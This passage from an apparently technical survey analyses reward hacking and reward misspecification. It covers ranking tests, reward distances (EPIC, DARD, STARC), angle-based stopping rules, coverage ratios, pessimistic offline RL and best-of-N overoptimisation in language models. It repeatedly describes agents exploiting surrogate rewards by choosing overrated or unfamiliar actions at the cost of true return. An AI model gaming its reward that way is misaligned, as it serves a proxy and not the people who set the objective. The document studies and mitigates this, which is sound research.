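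This doesn't contradict the result that no robust reduction to discounted reward exists, because a small error in the model can greatly change the estimated average reward. If the agent believes staying in the safe room fails with probability 0.001 per step when in fact it never fails, it estimates the average reward for staying as 0 instead of 1. The translation solves the problem of early stopping but makes it harder for the agent to find a policy with small surrogate regret.

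The paper's learning algorithm solves a series of discounted problems. In round k it uses a discount factor of 1 − 1/k, an error tolerance of 1/k and a failure probability of 1/k². The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail, and from some round onwards every policy the algorithm produces is optimal. But the number of rounds this takes can't be bounded, because no algorithm can guarantee a near-optimal average reward within a number of steps fixed in advance.

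The reward machine can also be enormous, because it needs a separate internal state for each possible record of transitions. With ten environment states, two actions and a two-state automaton, the product process has 400 conceivable transitions, so there are up to 2⁴⁰⁰ possible records. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, even without knowing their probabilities, the machine needs only one more state than the automaton.

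*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) gives a learning method for a narrower class, absolute liveness rules, which an agent can still satisfy after any finite stretch of behaviour. "Visit the charger again and again" qualifies, but "never enter a bad state" doesn't. In the paper's setting, either no policy has any chance of satisfying such a rule or some policy is certain to satisfy it, so the agent never has to choose between success probabilities of 0.9 and 1.

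## Can a test on the two rewards predict the loss?

Computing the worst-case regret curve takes at least as much work as solving the task under both rewards, so researchers have looked for tests that compare the rewards directly, before training an agent. Some tests check whether the rewards rank any two policies in opposite orders. Others measure a distance between the rewards that ignores harmless differences such as scale and potential-based shaping.

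### Agreement in ranking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two rewards *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ with

J_R(π) > J_R(π′) and J_R̂(π) < J_R̂(π′).

Otherwise the rewards are *unhackable* on that set, which means that changing policy within the set to raise the surrogate return can never lower the true return. This holds at every point in training and for any learning algorithm. Skalse and colleagues wanted a guarantee this broad because it is hard to predict which policies an algorithm will pass through or where it will stop.

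The paper's example is a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean, with a true reward of 1 per room. If the surrogate gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom but nothing for the kitchen, the two rewards are unhackable. If it gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms, they are hackable, because cleaning only the attic earns more surrogate reward than cleaning the other two rooms but less true reward. A surrogate that ignores differences in value between rooms can also be hackable or unhackable. If it gives 1 for every room, it is unhackable when the true values are 1, 1.5 and 2, but hackable when they are 1, 1.5 and 3, because the last room is then worth more than the other two together.

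These conclusions assume that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Suppose it can also toss a coin and clean the attic only on heads. Under the surrogate that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, this policy earns 0.5 on average, while cleaning only the kitchen earns 0. The true returns are 0.5 and 1, which reverses the order, so the two rewards are now hackable.

Skalse and colleagues prove that randomising always has this effect, except in two uninteresting cases. Suppose a set of policies contains an open set, meaning that it includes some policy and every policy with sufficiently similar action probabilities. If two rewards are unhackable on such a set, either they rank all its policies identically or at least one of them gives every policy in the set the same return. On the set of all policies, a surrogate therefore passes the test only if it gives every policy the same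 return or differs from the true reward by some combination of positive scaling, potential-based shaping and redistribution between next states.

Return is linear in the occupancy measure, so policies with the same return lie on a flat slice through the polytope, and slices for different returns are parallel. In the one-state example, the polytope is a triangle and the slices are lines. If the slices for one reward aren't parallel to the slices for the other, then from any point inside the polytope, some step raises one return and lowers the other. That step can be made small enough to stay within any open set of policies around the point.

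Ignoring bad policies doesn't avoid the theorem, because the set of policies within some positive distance of the surrogate's optimum also contains an open set. The theorem applies to the set of nearly deterministic policies for the same reason.

### Finite sets of policies

A finite set of policies may not allow such a step. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any reward and almost any finite set of policies, a second reward exists that is unhackable with the first, ranks the policies differently and doesn't give them all the same return.

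To find such a surrogate, they gradually turn the original reward into its negative. Every strict preference must become a tie before it reverses, and they stop at the first tie. In the one-state example, where a, b and c have true rewards of 1, 0.95 and 0, this could produce a surrogate of 1, 1 and 0, which no longer distinguishes a from b but still puts both above c.

The original theorem required only two policies with different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects this by also requiring that the visit counts do not all lie on one line. If they do, the difference in return between any two policies is a multiple of the same number, so if two policies with different visit counts tie, all the policies tie. With only two actions in the one-state example, a surrogate can only rank the policies correctly, reverse their order or give them all the same return. The correction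 is minor, and most policy sets easily meet the condition.

A finite process has finitely many deterministic policies, so the existence result covers them. But many learning algorithms adjust action probabilities gradually and pass through randomised policies, to which the negative theorem applies.

### Too strict, and sometimes too weak

A fifth surrogate for the one-state example gives actions a, b and c rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. It is hackable because switching from always taking b to taking a 60 per cent of the time and c otherwise raises the surrogate return from 5 to 6 but lowers the true return from 9.5 to 6.

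This disagreement does not harm an agent that trains to near the optimum. Always taking b has a surrogate regret of 5 and a true regret of 0.5, and always taking c has a regret of 10 under both. True regret therefore never exceeds surrogate regret, and W(δ) = δ, the same curve as for potential-based shaping. The surrogate fails the ranking test only because its gap between a and b is too large.

Conversely, a surrogate with ties can pass the test even though inclusion of optimal policies fails. This happens with a surrogate that gives 0 for everything, which is unhackable with any true reward. It also happens with the surrogate with rewards of 1, 1 and 0, which is unhackable on the three deterministic policies. Passing the test guarantees inclusion only if the surrogate doesn't give its highest value to both a truly optimal policy and a worse one.

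Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". The theorem supports the first claim but not the second, as Surrogate 5 illustrates. They acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, and that hackability is far from a guarantee that hacking will occur. One reason is that the definition treats both directions of disagreement alike, so a policy with a low surrogate return and a high true return makes a pair of rewards hackable, even though training on the surrogate is unlikely to find it. In their example, a robot learning to wash dishes won't solve climate change by chance. They suggest counting only disagreements above some size, or weighting each by the chance that training encounters it. Laidlaw and colleagues later defined hacking by whether the surrogate-optimal policy does worse than a reference policy.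 *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict.

### When the model of the environment is wrong

An agent that plans in a learned model can have the right reward and still rank policies wrongly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls two transition models *exploitable* if some policy has a strictly higher return than another in one model and a strictly lower return in the other.

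Skalse and colleagues' proof doesn't apply to models, because return isn't linear in the transition probabilities. The paper's proof instead uses the fact that return is a ratio of two polynomials in the policy's action probabilities. At any policy, each model has a direction of change that raises its return fastest. If the two directions differ, some small step raises the return in one model and lowers it in the other. If they agree throughout an open set of policies, the two models must rank all policies identically, because return has this ratio form. So on any set of policies that contains an open set, two models are exploitable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. The same argument gives another proof of the theorem for rewards.

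The existence result for finite sets has no counterpart here. In the paper's counterexample, one policy earns the maximum reward in every state, another earns nothing and the third earns something in between. Every possible model ranks the three correctly, so no unexploitable pair with different rankings exists. This rules out a general existence theorem, but it doesn't make small policy sets dangerous.

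Since exact agreement is so rare, the paper introduces a tolerance, t. Two models are exploitable beyond t only if each prefers a different policy and both prefer theirs by more than t. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let m be the largest share of next-state probability that the models allocate differently for any state and action. No disagreement beyond t is possible if 1/(1 − γ) is at most the *safe horizon*,

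H = ½ · [1 + t + √((1 − t)² + 4t/m)].

For a tolerance of 1, this simplifies to 1 + √(1/m). A model that misplaces 1 per cent of the probability has a safe horizon of 11, which allows a discount factor of up to 0.909. Planning at γ = 0.99 requires a model that misplaces no more than about 0.01 per cent. The paper also gives a cruder rule, that 1/(1 − γ) should be below √(t/m).

The proof uses Lobel and Parr's tight simulation lemma, which limits every policy's value error to some B. If each model preferred a different policy by more than t, adding the two differences would give 2B > 2t, which is impossible if B is at most t. The horizon can't be longer in general, because the paper gives a two-state process that reaches it exactly.

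The relaxed definition alone is a weak form of safety. If π′ is better than π by 0.01 in the model but worse by 10 in reality, the two models still count as unexploitable at a tolerance of 0.02, yet an agent that chooses π′ loses 10. The safe horizon gives a stronger guarantee. Within it, the model's value for every policy is within t of the true value, so a policy that is optimal in the model has a true regret of at most 2t.

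### Closeness after harmless changes

Distances avoid the all-or-nothing verdict of a ranking test. We can build one on the closeness bound by removing harmless differences before measuring the error. Suppose that at every step

R̂(s, a, s′) = c · [R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + error,

where c is positive and the error is never larger than ε in size. Shaping lowers every policy's return by the same amount, the expected potential of the starting state, which we can call φ. For every policy π,

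J_R̂(π) = c · [J_R(π) − φ] + e(π), where |e(π)| ≤ ε/(1 − γ).

When we compare the best true policy with a trained policy whose surrogate regret is δ, φ cancels. The argument behind the closeness bound then limits c times the true regret to δ + 2ε/(1 − γ), so

true regret ≤ (δ + 2ε/(1 − γ))/c.

This reduces to the ordinary closeness bound when c = 1, δ = 0 and there is no shaping, and to the exact result for scaling and shaping when ε = 0.

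In the three-state chain, the combined bound is much tighter than the closeness bound. The true reward is 10 for reaching state 3, the potentials are 4, 6 and 0, and γ is 0.9. Suppose the surrogate is twice the shaped reward, plus errors of up to 0.1. The surrogate and true rewards can then differ by up to 4.9, so the closeness bound allows a loss of 98, even though the best return is 9. The combined bound is (2 × 0.1/0.1)/2 = 1. Every deterministic policy that isn't optimal from state 1 earns 0, a loss of 9, so a bound of 1 implies that every surrogate-optimal policy earns 9.

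Anyone who knows both rewards can search for the c and Φ that give the lowest bound. Dividing the surrogate by c makes this search a linear programme whose unknowns are 1/c, the potentials and the largest remaining error. Published distances instead use a formula to convert each reward to a standard form.

### EPIC, DARD and STARC

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced the first of these distances, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It takes three steps:

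1. Choose a probability distribution over states and another over actions, and draw states S and S′ and an action A independently from them. Replace the reward with its *canonical form*, R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].
2. Evaluate both canonical rewards on random transitions and compute their correlation, ρ. This ignores scale.
3. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

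The averages in step 1 exactly cancel any shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) added to the reward, so shaping doesn't change the canonical form. EPIC can also be computed without transition probabilities. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* proves that the EPIC distance bounds the regret of optimal policies. It also finds that the distance between a learned reward and the true reward predicts how well policies trained on the learned reward perform, even in unseen environments.

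But independently drawn states produce transitions that never occur, such as a direct jump from state 1 to state 3 in the chain. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that using them evaluates learned rewards outside their training distribution, where their values are inaccurate. Impossible transitions can also hide a disagreement between rewards. Suppose two rewards both give 1,000 for the impossible jump but are negatives of each other on every real transition. The jump dominates the correlation, so EPIC gives a distance close to 0, although the rewards rank all policies in opposite orders.

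EPIC's regret bound is proportional to the overall size of the reward, which can be large even when the best and worst returns are almost equal. Skalse and colleagues extend the bound to any pair of policies in their paper on STARC, but they also prove that EPIC gives no upper bound on loss as a share of the range of returns. EPIC gives no lower bound either, since some pairs of rewards have a positive EPIC distance but rank policies identically in every environment.

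DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), from *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, keeps the correlation step but draws next states from the environment's own transition probabilities. Its canonical form is

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)],

where S′ follows s and S″ follows s′. The last term still pairs an S′ and an S″ that may never occur in sequence. Skalse and colleagues use this to construct a counterexample with three states that the agent visits in a fixed cycle. Two rewards are 0 on every possible transition and differ only on impossible ones, so every policy earns 0 under both, yet their DARD distance is positive. The paper that introduced DARD proves no regret bound, and it isn't clear that a reward and its canonical form always rank policies the same way.

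STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances. Its canonical form must also remove redistribution between next states. One choice uses any fixed policy π, such as choosing actions at random:

E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′)] − V(s),

where S′ is the next state and V(s) is π's return from s. This is how much better it is to take a once and then follow π than to follow π from the start. Shaping changes V by −Φ, which cancels the shaping terms, and redistribution leaves the expected reward unchanged. The method then divides each canonical reward by its size and measures the distance between the results. It doesn't need a formula for the transition probabilities if it can sample transitions.

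| Distance | Differences ignored | Upper bound on loss | Lower bound on worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | Scale, shaping | Relative to the size of the reward only | No |
| DARD | Scale, shaping | None proved | No, at least in some environments |
| STARC | Scale, shaping, redistribution | Relative to the range of returns | Yes |

Skalse and colleagues prove two bounds for STARC, with positive constants U and L. If the surrogate ranks policy B at least as high as policy A, switching from A to B loses a fraction of the range of true returns that is at most U times the STARC distance. For some such pair of policies, the fraction lost is at least L times the distance. The upper bound has essentially the same proof as the combined bound. Any other distance that satisfies both bounds differs from STARC by at most constant factors.

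These constants depend on the environment, and U may be too large for the upper bound to be useful for a particular surrogate. The lower bound concerns the worst pair of policies, which may be unrelated to what a trained agent does. The five surrogates for the one-state example show the difference. In that example, all three canonical forms subtract the average reward. Sizes and distances in the table are Euclidean.

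| Surrogate | Rewards for a, b, c | STARC distance | Largest loss between two policies | True regret at the surrogate's optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100, 95, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.97, 0.98, 0 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.47 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 1, 0.5, 0.999 | 1.71 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 1, 0.95, 1.1 | 1.96 | 10 | 10 |

The distance predicts the largest loss between two policies well. When the distance isn't 0, that loss, as a share of the range of returns, is always between 0.5 and 1.2 times the distance. But the distance doesn't predict regret at the surrogate's optimum. Surrogate 2 is much closer to the true reward than Surrogates 4 and 5, yet it is the only one of the three whose optimum is wrong. A designer can therefore take reassurance from a small distance, but a large distance doesn't mean that the trained agent will do badly.

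### How well the distances predict regret

Even without a guarantee, a distance between the two rewards might predict regret at the optimum on average. Skalse and colleagues tested this on random Markov decision processes with 32 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.95. They generated 49,152 pairs of rewards and measured how well 223 distances correlated with regret, considering only optimal policies. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the corresponding version of STARC.

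The correlation also depended on the norm, the formula for measuring size and distance. Adding up absolute values instead of using Euclidean length raised STARC's correlation to 0.873. With EPIC's canonical form, using norms based on the largest single entry lowered the correlation from 0.778 to 0.052.

Random rewards in random environments are a limited test, because a designer's mistakes aren't random. The distance is also harder to estimate in larger environments. The same team compared rewards for a simulated robot arm with continuous states and actions, where they had to estimate everything from samples. Adding random potential-based shaping to the true reward gave an estimated distance of 0.90, although the actual distance is 0. Adding a second, less important target gave 1.26, a random reward gave 1.38, and the negative of the true reward gave 1.71. The order is as expected, but a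 designer couldn't tell from an estimate of 0.90 that the surrogate was harmless. According to the paper, the estimate is probably too high because it sums absolute values, so random errors add up instead of cancelling.

*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) studies how to compare rewards when transitions are sparse. It still requires rewards that differ only by shaping to count as equivalent.

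### The angle between two rewards

Karwowski and colleagues use a STARC distance that is easier to picture. They project both rewards onto the flat space that contains the polytope of occupancy measures and measure the angle between the projections. An angle of 0 degrees means the rewards rank all policies in the same order, and 180 degrees means they rank them in the opposite order. In the one-state example, the angle from the true reward is about 3 degrees for Surrogate 2, 27 for Surrogate 5, 117 for Surrogate 4 and 158 for Surrogate 3.

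The angle helps explain why the true return often rises during training and then falls, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. Suppose an agent starts at a policy inside the polytope and always moves in the direction that raises its surrogate return fastest. It moves straight along the projected surrogate until it reaches the polytope's boundary. If the angle is below 90 degrees, this raises the true return too. The agent then has to turn and follow the boundary, and this new direction may lower the true return.

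This happens with Surrogate 2. An agent that starts by taking each action equally often has a true return of 6.5. It shifts from c to a and b in almost equal amounts until it no longer takes c, and its true return is then 9.749. After that, it can raise the surrogate return only by replacing a with b, which adds 0.05 to the surrogate return but lowers the true return to 9.5.

How small the angle has to be depends on the polytope and the true reward. Here, any surrogate within 2.5 degrees of the true reward ranks a above b, so the two have the same optimum. Surrogate 2 is just outside that range.

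Karwowski and colleagues tested how common such drops are in a sample of grid worlds, random processes and tree-shaped processes. They blended each true reward with a second random reward to produce surrogates at different angles, then trained policies on each surrogate with increasing optimisation pressure. The true return eventually fell in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 cases. This figure depends on how they generated the rewards, so it isn't an estimate of how often the true return would fall with surrogates that people design.

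### When to stop training

If a designer knows that the angle is at most θ, Karwowski and colleagues can say when further training might be harmful. Consider a step that raises the surrogate return, and let φ be the angle between that step and the projected surrogate. A true reward within θ of the surrogate could be at an angle of up to φ + θ from the step, and the step lowers the true return if this angle exceeds 90 degrees. This is possible exactly when cos φ < sin θ. Their rule is therefore to stop before the first step for which

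(gain in surrogate return)/(distance moved in visit counts) < sin θ × (length of the projected surrogate).

If the gain per unit of distance never rises during training, as in steepest ascent, every later step would also fail this test. The policy at the stopping point then has the highest worst-case true return of any policy along the path.

For Surrogate 2, with θ set to the actual angle, the last step gains 0.007 per unit of distance. This is below the threshold of 0.042, so the agent stops at a true return of 9.749 and avoids the drop to 9.5. For Surrogate 5, the last step gains 0.354, which is above the threshold of 0.326, so the agent continues to the best return, 10. But if the designer knew only that the angle is below 35 degrees, the threshold would rise to 0.406, and the agent would stop at 9.83 even though the next step would have increased the true return.

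In the experiments, the rule prevented every drop in true return, but it often gave up a lot of true reward. The average loss ranged from about 10 per cent in random processes to 44 per cent in a grid world with a cliff. Losses were smaller when θ was small. In random processes, the median loss was about 0.1 per cent, so a minority of cases accounted for most of the average. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a drop is essential, since ordinary training can end with a higher true return.

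They also derive a training objective that isn't restricted to one path. The objective is the surrogate return minus a penalty that grows with θ and with the part of the visit counts perpendicular to the projected surrogate. Maximising it gives the policy with the best worst-case return over all true rewards of a given size within θ of the surrogate.

Both methods depend on θ. If the actual angle is larger than θ, the agent can lose as much as it would have without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the learning method and the amount of training data, or by having experts evaluate the true reward directly. The rule also uses visit counts, which are hard to estimate in large environments.

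## What if the surrogate is accurate only on the data it was learned from?

The closeness bound requires a limit on the reward error at every state-action pair, but such a limit is rarely known for a reward learned from data. The usual method is to fit a reward model to the true reward on a set of labelled examples, then estimate its average error by testing it on more examples of the same kind. This average can be small even when the error at some pairs is large, because a pair that makes up one example in a thousand adds only a thousandth of its error to the average, and a pair that never appears adds nothing.

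Surrogate 3, for example, has no error on data that never contain action c, but it gives c a reward of 1.1 instead of 0, so the agent always takes c. Optimisation tends to cause this kind of failure because an agent searching for high surrogate rewards finds actions that the surrogate overrates as well as actions that are good. The largest errors are usually at unfamiliar actions, so the agent often ends up choosing one of those.

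### From average error to error in return

Let μ(s, a) be the share of the data at each state-action pair, and let ε̄ be the surrogate's average error on the data:

ε̄ = Σ μ(s, a) · |R̂(s, a) − R(s, a)|.

A policy's discounted visits add up to 1/(1 − γ), so (1 − γ)d_π(s, a) is the share of its visits that go to a given pair. The policy's *coverage ratio* compares the two shares at the pair where the data fall furthest short:

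C(π) = the largest value of (1 − γ)d_π(s, a) / μ(s, a) over all pairs that π visits.

If π visits a pair that never appears in the data, C(π) is infinite.

The error in a policy's return is at most Σ d_π(s, a) · |R̂(s, a) − R(s, a)|. By the definition of C(π), each d_π(s, a) is at most C(π) · μ(s, a)/(1 − γ). Substituting this into the sum gives

|J_R̂(π) − J_R(π)| ≤ C(π) · ε̄/(1 − γ).

Suppose the data for Surrogate 3 are 50 per cent a, 49.9 per cent b and 0.1 per cent c. The average error is 0.001 × 1.1 = 0.0011. With γ = 0.9, always taking a has a coverage ratio of 2, so the surrogate misstates its return by at most 0.022. Always taking c has a coverage ratio of 1,000, so the bound on the error is 11, which is exactly how much the surrogate overstates its return.

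Many reward models minimise squared error instead. If ε₂ is the root-mean-square error on the data, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a bound of √C(π) · ε₂/(1 − γ). This bound grows only with the square root of C(π), but ε₂ is more sensitive than ε̄ to rare large errors. Here ε₂ is 0.035, about 30 times ε̄, and the bound for c is again 11.

### Which policies the data must cover

The argument behind the closeness bound now gives

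true regret ≤ [C(π*) + C(π̂)] · ε̄/(1 − γ) + δ,

where π* is truly optimal and π̂ is the trained policy, with surrogate regret δ. A designer can often make C(π*) small by including demonstrations from an expert. But π̂ depends on the surrogate's errors, so nobody knows before training which policy it will be. A guarantee in advance therefore needs a finite coverage ratio for every policy that training might produce. This is demanding even in a single state. With n actions, at least one action makes up no more than 1/n of the data, so always taking it has a coverage ratio of at least n.

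After training, the designer can estimate C(π̂) by comparing the policy's behaviour with the data. If C(π̂) is very large, the average error on the old data is no longer useful evidence of the surrogate's accuracy on the policy's new behaviour, and the designer needs labels for that behaviour.

### Underrated and overrated policies

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, study agents that have to learn from a fixed dataset without trying anything new. Their first theorem applies to any decision-maker who picks the option with the highest proxy score. For policies and returns, it states that the true regret of a surrogate-optimal policy is at most the sum of two terms:

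- the smallest value, over all policies π, of [J_R(π*) − J_R(π)] + [J_R(π) − J_R̂(π)];
- the largest value, over all policies π, of J_R̂(π) − J_R(π).

The first term is small if the surrogate doesn't underrate at least one good policy by much, but the second is small only if the surrogate doesn't overrate any policy by much, including bad or obscure ones.

The proof splits the regret into three parts, as for the closeness bound, but uses the surrogate return of an arbitrary policy π instead of that of π*. The regret is then at most the largest amount by which the surrogate overestimates any policy's return, plus the difference J_R(π*) − J_R̂(π). Choosing π to minimize this difference gives the theorem.

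In the first term, J_R(π) cancels, leaving the best true return minus the best surrogate return. The bound therefore equals the actual regret whenever the agent picks the policy that the surrogate overrates most. For Surrogate 3, the two terms are 10 − 11 = −1 and 11, and the regret is 10. For Surrogate 2, they are 0.2 and 0.3, and the regret is 0.5, whereas the closeness bound is 0.6. The bound can also be far too high. Surrogate 4 gives a, b and c rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0.999, so it overrates always taking c by 9.99, but the agent takes a and the regret is 0.

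Expert demonstrations reduce the first term but do little for the second. Buckman and colleagues argue that agents that take their estimates at face value will typically come close to the worst case in real tasks, because most policies are bad and the data contain little information about most of them. An agent that overrates several unfamiliar policies will probably pick a bad one. This argument is informal, and its strength depends on how well the learned reward generalises to unfamiliar behaviour.

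### Pessimism

An agent can avoid the second term by choosing the policy with the best lower estimate of return, an approach called *pessimism*. Suppose the designer has an uncertainty estimate u(s, a) that is at least as large as the surrogate's error at every pair. The agent then trains on R̂ − u instead of R̂. Let π̂ be the best policy for this new reward, and compare it with any other policy π:

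1. R̂ − u never exceeds the true reward, so the true return of π̂ is at least its pessimistic return.
2. The pessimistic return of π̂ is at least that of π, because π̂ is optimal for R̂ − u.
3. The pessimistic reward is below the true reward by at most 2u at each pair, so the pessimistic return of π is below its true return by at most 2 Σ d_π(s, a) · u(s, a).

Together these give

J_R(π) − J_R(π̂) ≤ 2 Σ d_π(s, a) · u(s, a).

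The bound depends on the uncertainty u only along the comparison policy's path. If ū is the average of u over the data, the right-hand side is at most 2C(π) · ū/(1 − γ), so only one good policy needs a finite coverage ratio. If u equals ε everywhere, the bound is 2ε/(1 − γ), the same as the closeness bound.

For Surrogate 3, suppose u is 0.01 for actions a and b, and 1.1 for c. The pessimistic rewards are then 0.99, 0.94 and 0, so the agent takes action a. The guarantee limits the loss relative to always taking action a to 0.2, and the actual loss is 0.

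The penalty helps only because it differs between actions. Buckman and colleagues point out that subtracting the same large constant from every policy's estimated value achieves nothing, because it lowers the overestimates in the second term but raises the first term by the same amount.

They also analyse partial pessimism, which subtracts α times the uncertainty for some α between 0 and 1. Let U(π) be the total uncertainty about a policy's value. In their setting this also covers errors in the estimated transitions. Then the penalised value is too low by at most (1 + α)U(π) and too high by at most (1 − α)U(π). With high probability, regret is therefore at most the sum of

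- the smallest value, over all policies π, of the true regret of π plus (1 + α)U(π);
- (1 − α) times the largest U(π) of any policy.

At α = 0, the agent uses its estimates without adjusting for uncertainty. At α = 1, the second term disappears, but the uncertainty in the first term is twice as large as at α = 0. Buckman and colleagues note that the best α is generally in between.

A pessimistic agent may reject an unfamiliar action that is better. If c's true reward were 1.1, as Surrogate 3 predicts, the agent would still take a and lose 1 unit of return. The agent can't tell which case it is in from data that contain only a and b.

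### A choice between a thousand actions

Buckman and colleagues illustrate the argument with a single choice among 1,000 actions, each of which gives a reward of 1 or 0. The first action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.99, and each of the others does so with probability 0.01. The dataset contains 10,000 trials of the first action and one trial of each of the others.

Suppose the agent picks the action with the highest average reward in the data. The first action's average will be about 0.99, and it is almost certain to be below 1. About ten of the 999 other actions will have paid out on their only trial, so their averages will be exactly 1. The chance that none of the 999 paid out is 0.99⁹⁹⁹, or about 0.00004. The agent therefore almost always picks an action whose true mean is 0.01, and loses 0.98 in expected reward.

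A pessimistic agent subtracts a margin for sampling noise. By Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least 95 per cent, every action's average after n trials is within

√(ln(2 × 1,000/0.05)/(2n))

of its true mean. For the first action the margin is 0.023, so its lower bound is about 0.967. For an action with one trial, the formula gives 2.3, but no average can be off by more than 1, so the lower bound is 0 even if the trial paid out. The agent picks the first action.

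Another million trials of the first action wouldn't help the agent that goes by averages, because its mistake comes from the other 999 actions. A second trial of each of those would reduce its chance of failure to about 10 per cent, and a third to about 0.1 per cent. So the example depends on extremely uneven data. Buckman and colleagues defend it as an analogy for tasks with many states, where the number of policies grows exponentially. The analogy isn't exact, because policies that visit the same states share data. An agent can be fairly certain about an untried policy if other policies have covered each of its steps.

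The example can also be changed to make pessimism the worse choice. If the first action gave a reward half the time and the others 90 per cent of the time, the agent that goes by averages would almost certainly pick one of the others and earn 0.9 on average, while the pessimistic agent would stay with the first action and earn 0.5.

### Experiments with fixed datasets

Buckman and colleagues tested these predictions in an 8 by 8 grid world with random rewards, where the agent moves in a random direction 20 per cent of the time. They compared an agent that copies the behaviour in the data, one that acts on its estimates without adjusting them, and two pessimistic agents. The first pessimistic agent subtracts an uncertainty estimate based on how often each action appears in the data, and the second penalises departures from the policy that collected the data. One experiment varied the data-collecting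 policy from random to optimal, with 2,000 recorded steps, and another varied the amount of data from 1 to 200,000 steps. They averaged the results over 1,000 trials.

The results followed the pattern the theory predicts. The agent that takes its estimates at face value did well on varied data but badly on data from a nearly optimal, mostly deterministic policy, because such data leave out most alternatives. Better demonstrations can therefore make this agent worse. The agent with the count-based penalty performed best overall and approached the optimum as the data grew. The agent penalised for departing from the data-collecting policy did better than a copy of that policy, but its penalty doesn't shrink with more data, so it isn't guaranteed to reach the optimum.

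They also trained neural networks on 500,000 steps from each of four simplified Atari games. Counting doesn't work for neural networks, because an update for one state changes the predictions for others. They knew of no other method that gave a valid uncertainty bound, so they tested only the penalty for departing from the data-collecting policy. The pessimistic agent successfully copied that policy when it was near-optimal, and did somewhat better than it when it was more random. In Freeway, however, the pessimistic agent barely improved on copying, while the agent without a penalty was close to optimal for intermediate mixtures of good and random data. These experiments used only three trials each, and performance oscillated widely during training.

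### Estimating the uncertainty

The guarantee for pessimism requires u to be large wherever the error is large, including where there are no labels. Any method for estimating u therefore has to assume something about how the reward behaves away from the data.

One option is to assume that the true reward and the reward model are both linear in some features of a response. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) does this for language models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's judgements of responses supply the reward. It bounds the error at each response by the error on the fine-tuning data multiplied by a factor that measures how unusual the response's features are. For example, if there is one feature and its mean square in the data is 1, a response with a feature value of 10 can have an error up to 10 times the root-mean-square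 error on the data. Linearity makes the bound finite even for responses that never appear in the data, but the bound fails if the reward isn't linear.

Another option is to train several reward models and measure how much they disagree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a formula that covers several ways of combining their scores. If r is a random draw from the possible rewards for a response, the pessimistic reward is

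−β · ln E[exp(−r/β)],

where β is the strength of the penalty that keeps the trained model close to its starting point. For large β this approaches the average score, and for small β it approaches the lowest. In between, it is roughly the average minus the variance divided by 2β. If two equally credible models score action c at 1.1 and 0, the average is 0.55. The formula gives 0.41 for β = 1 and 0.07 for β = 0.1.

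Disagreement is useful only if the models make different mistakes. Ten models trained on a and b might all give c a score of 1.1. The formula then gives 1.1 for any β, so the agent takes c, as it does under Surrogate 3.

### Picking the best of many responses

*Best-of-N sampling* is a simple example of how optimisation leads away from familiar data. A language model writes N responses to a prompt, and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. It can pick a given response only if that response appears among the N samples, and the chance of that is at most N times the chance of it appearing in a single sample. If the reward model's data resemble single samples, the coverage ratio is therefore at most N. If the average error on those data is 0.001, the expected error in the selected response's score can be as large as 0.512 at N = 512.

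Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, use a second, smaller network to measure how unusual a response is. They train it on typical responses to reproduce the reward model's internal features. Its error is small on familiar responses and large on unusual ones, so they subtract a multiple of that error from the reward. In their main experiments, they used one language model with 3 billion parameters and trained the second network only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They then tested the language model on new GSM8K problems, on the harder problems of MATH-500, and on the varied reasoning tasks of BigBench-Hard. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

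| Test | Reward only, at its best N | Reward only, N = 512 | Reward minus penalty, N = 512 | Penalty only, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

With the reward model alone, accuracy rises and then falls as N grows. The penalty prevents most of this fall on GSM8K, but picking the most typical response, without using the reward, does almost as well there and better on the other two tests. So most of the improvement at N = 512 comes from avoiding unusual responses, and on the harder tests using the reward model makes the choice worse. Yu and colleagues attribute this to misleading patterns the reward model has learned, such as giving higher scores to long, detailed answers.

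Accuracy also depends on the weight given to the penalty. On GSM8K at N = 512, it was 72.5 per cent with a weight of 0.2 and 81.0 per cent with a weight of 0.8. Choosing the weight well requires some correct answers to test against. Making the second network more accurate didn't help, because it then also reproduced the features of unusual responses and no longer detected them. The paper proves that the method beats ordinary best-of-N sampling, but only for linear rewards and under strong assumptions. In the experiments, the penalised reward isn't guaranteed to be below the true one.

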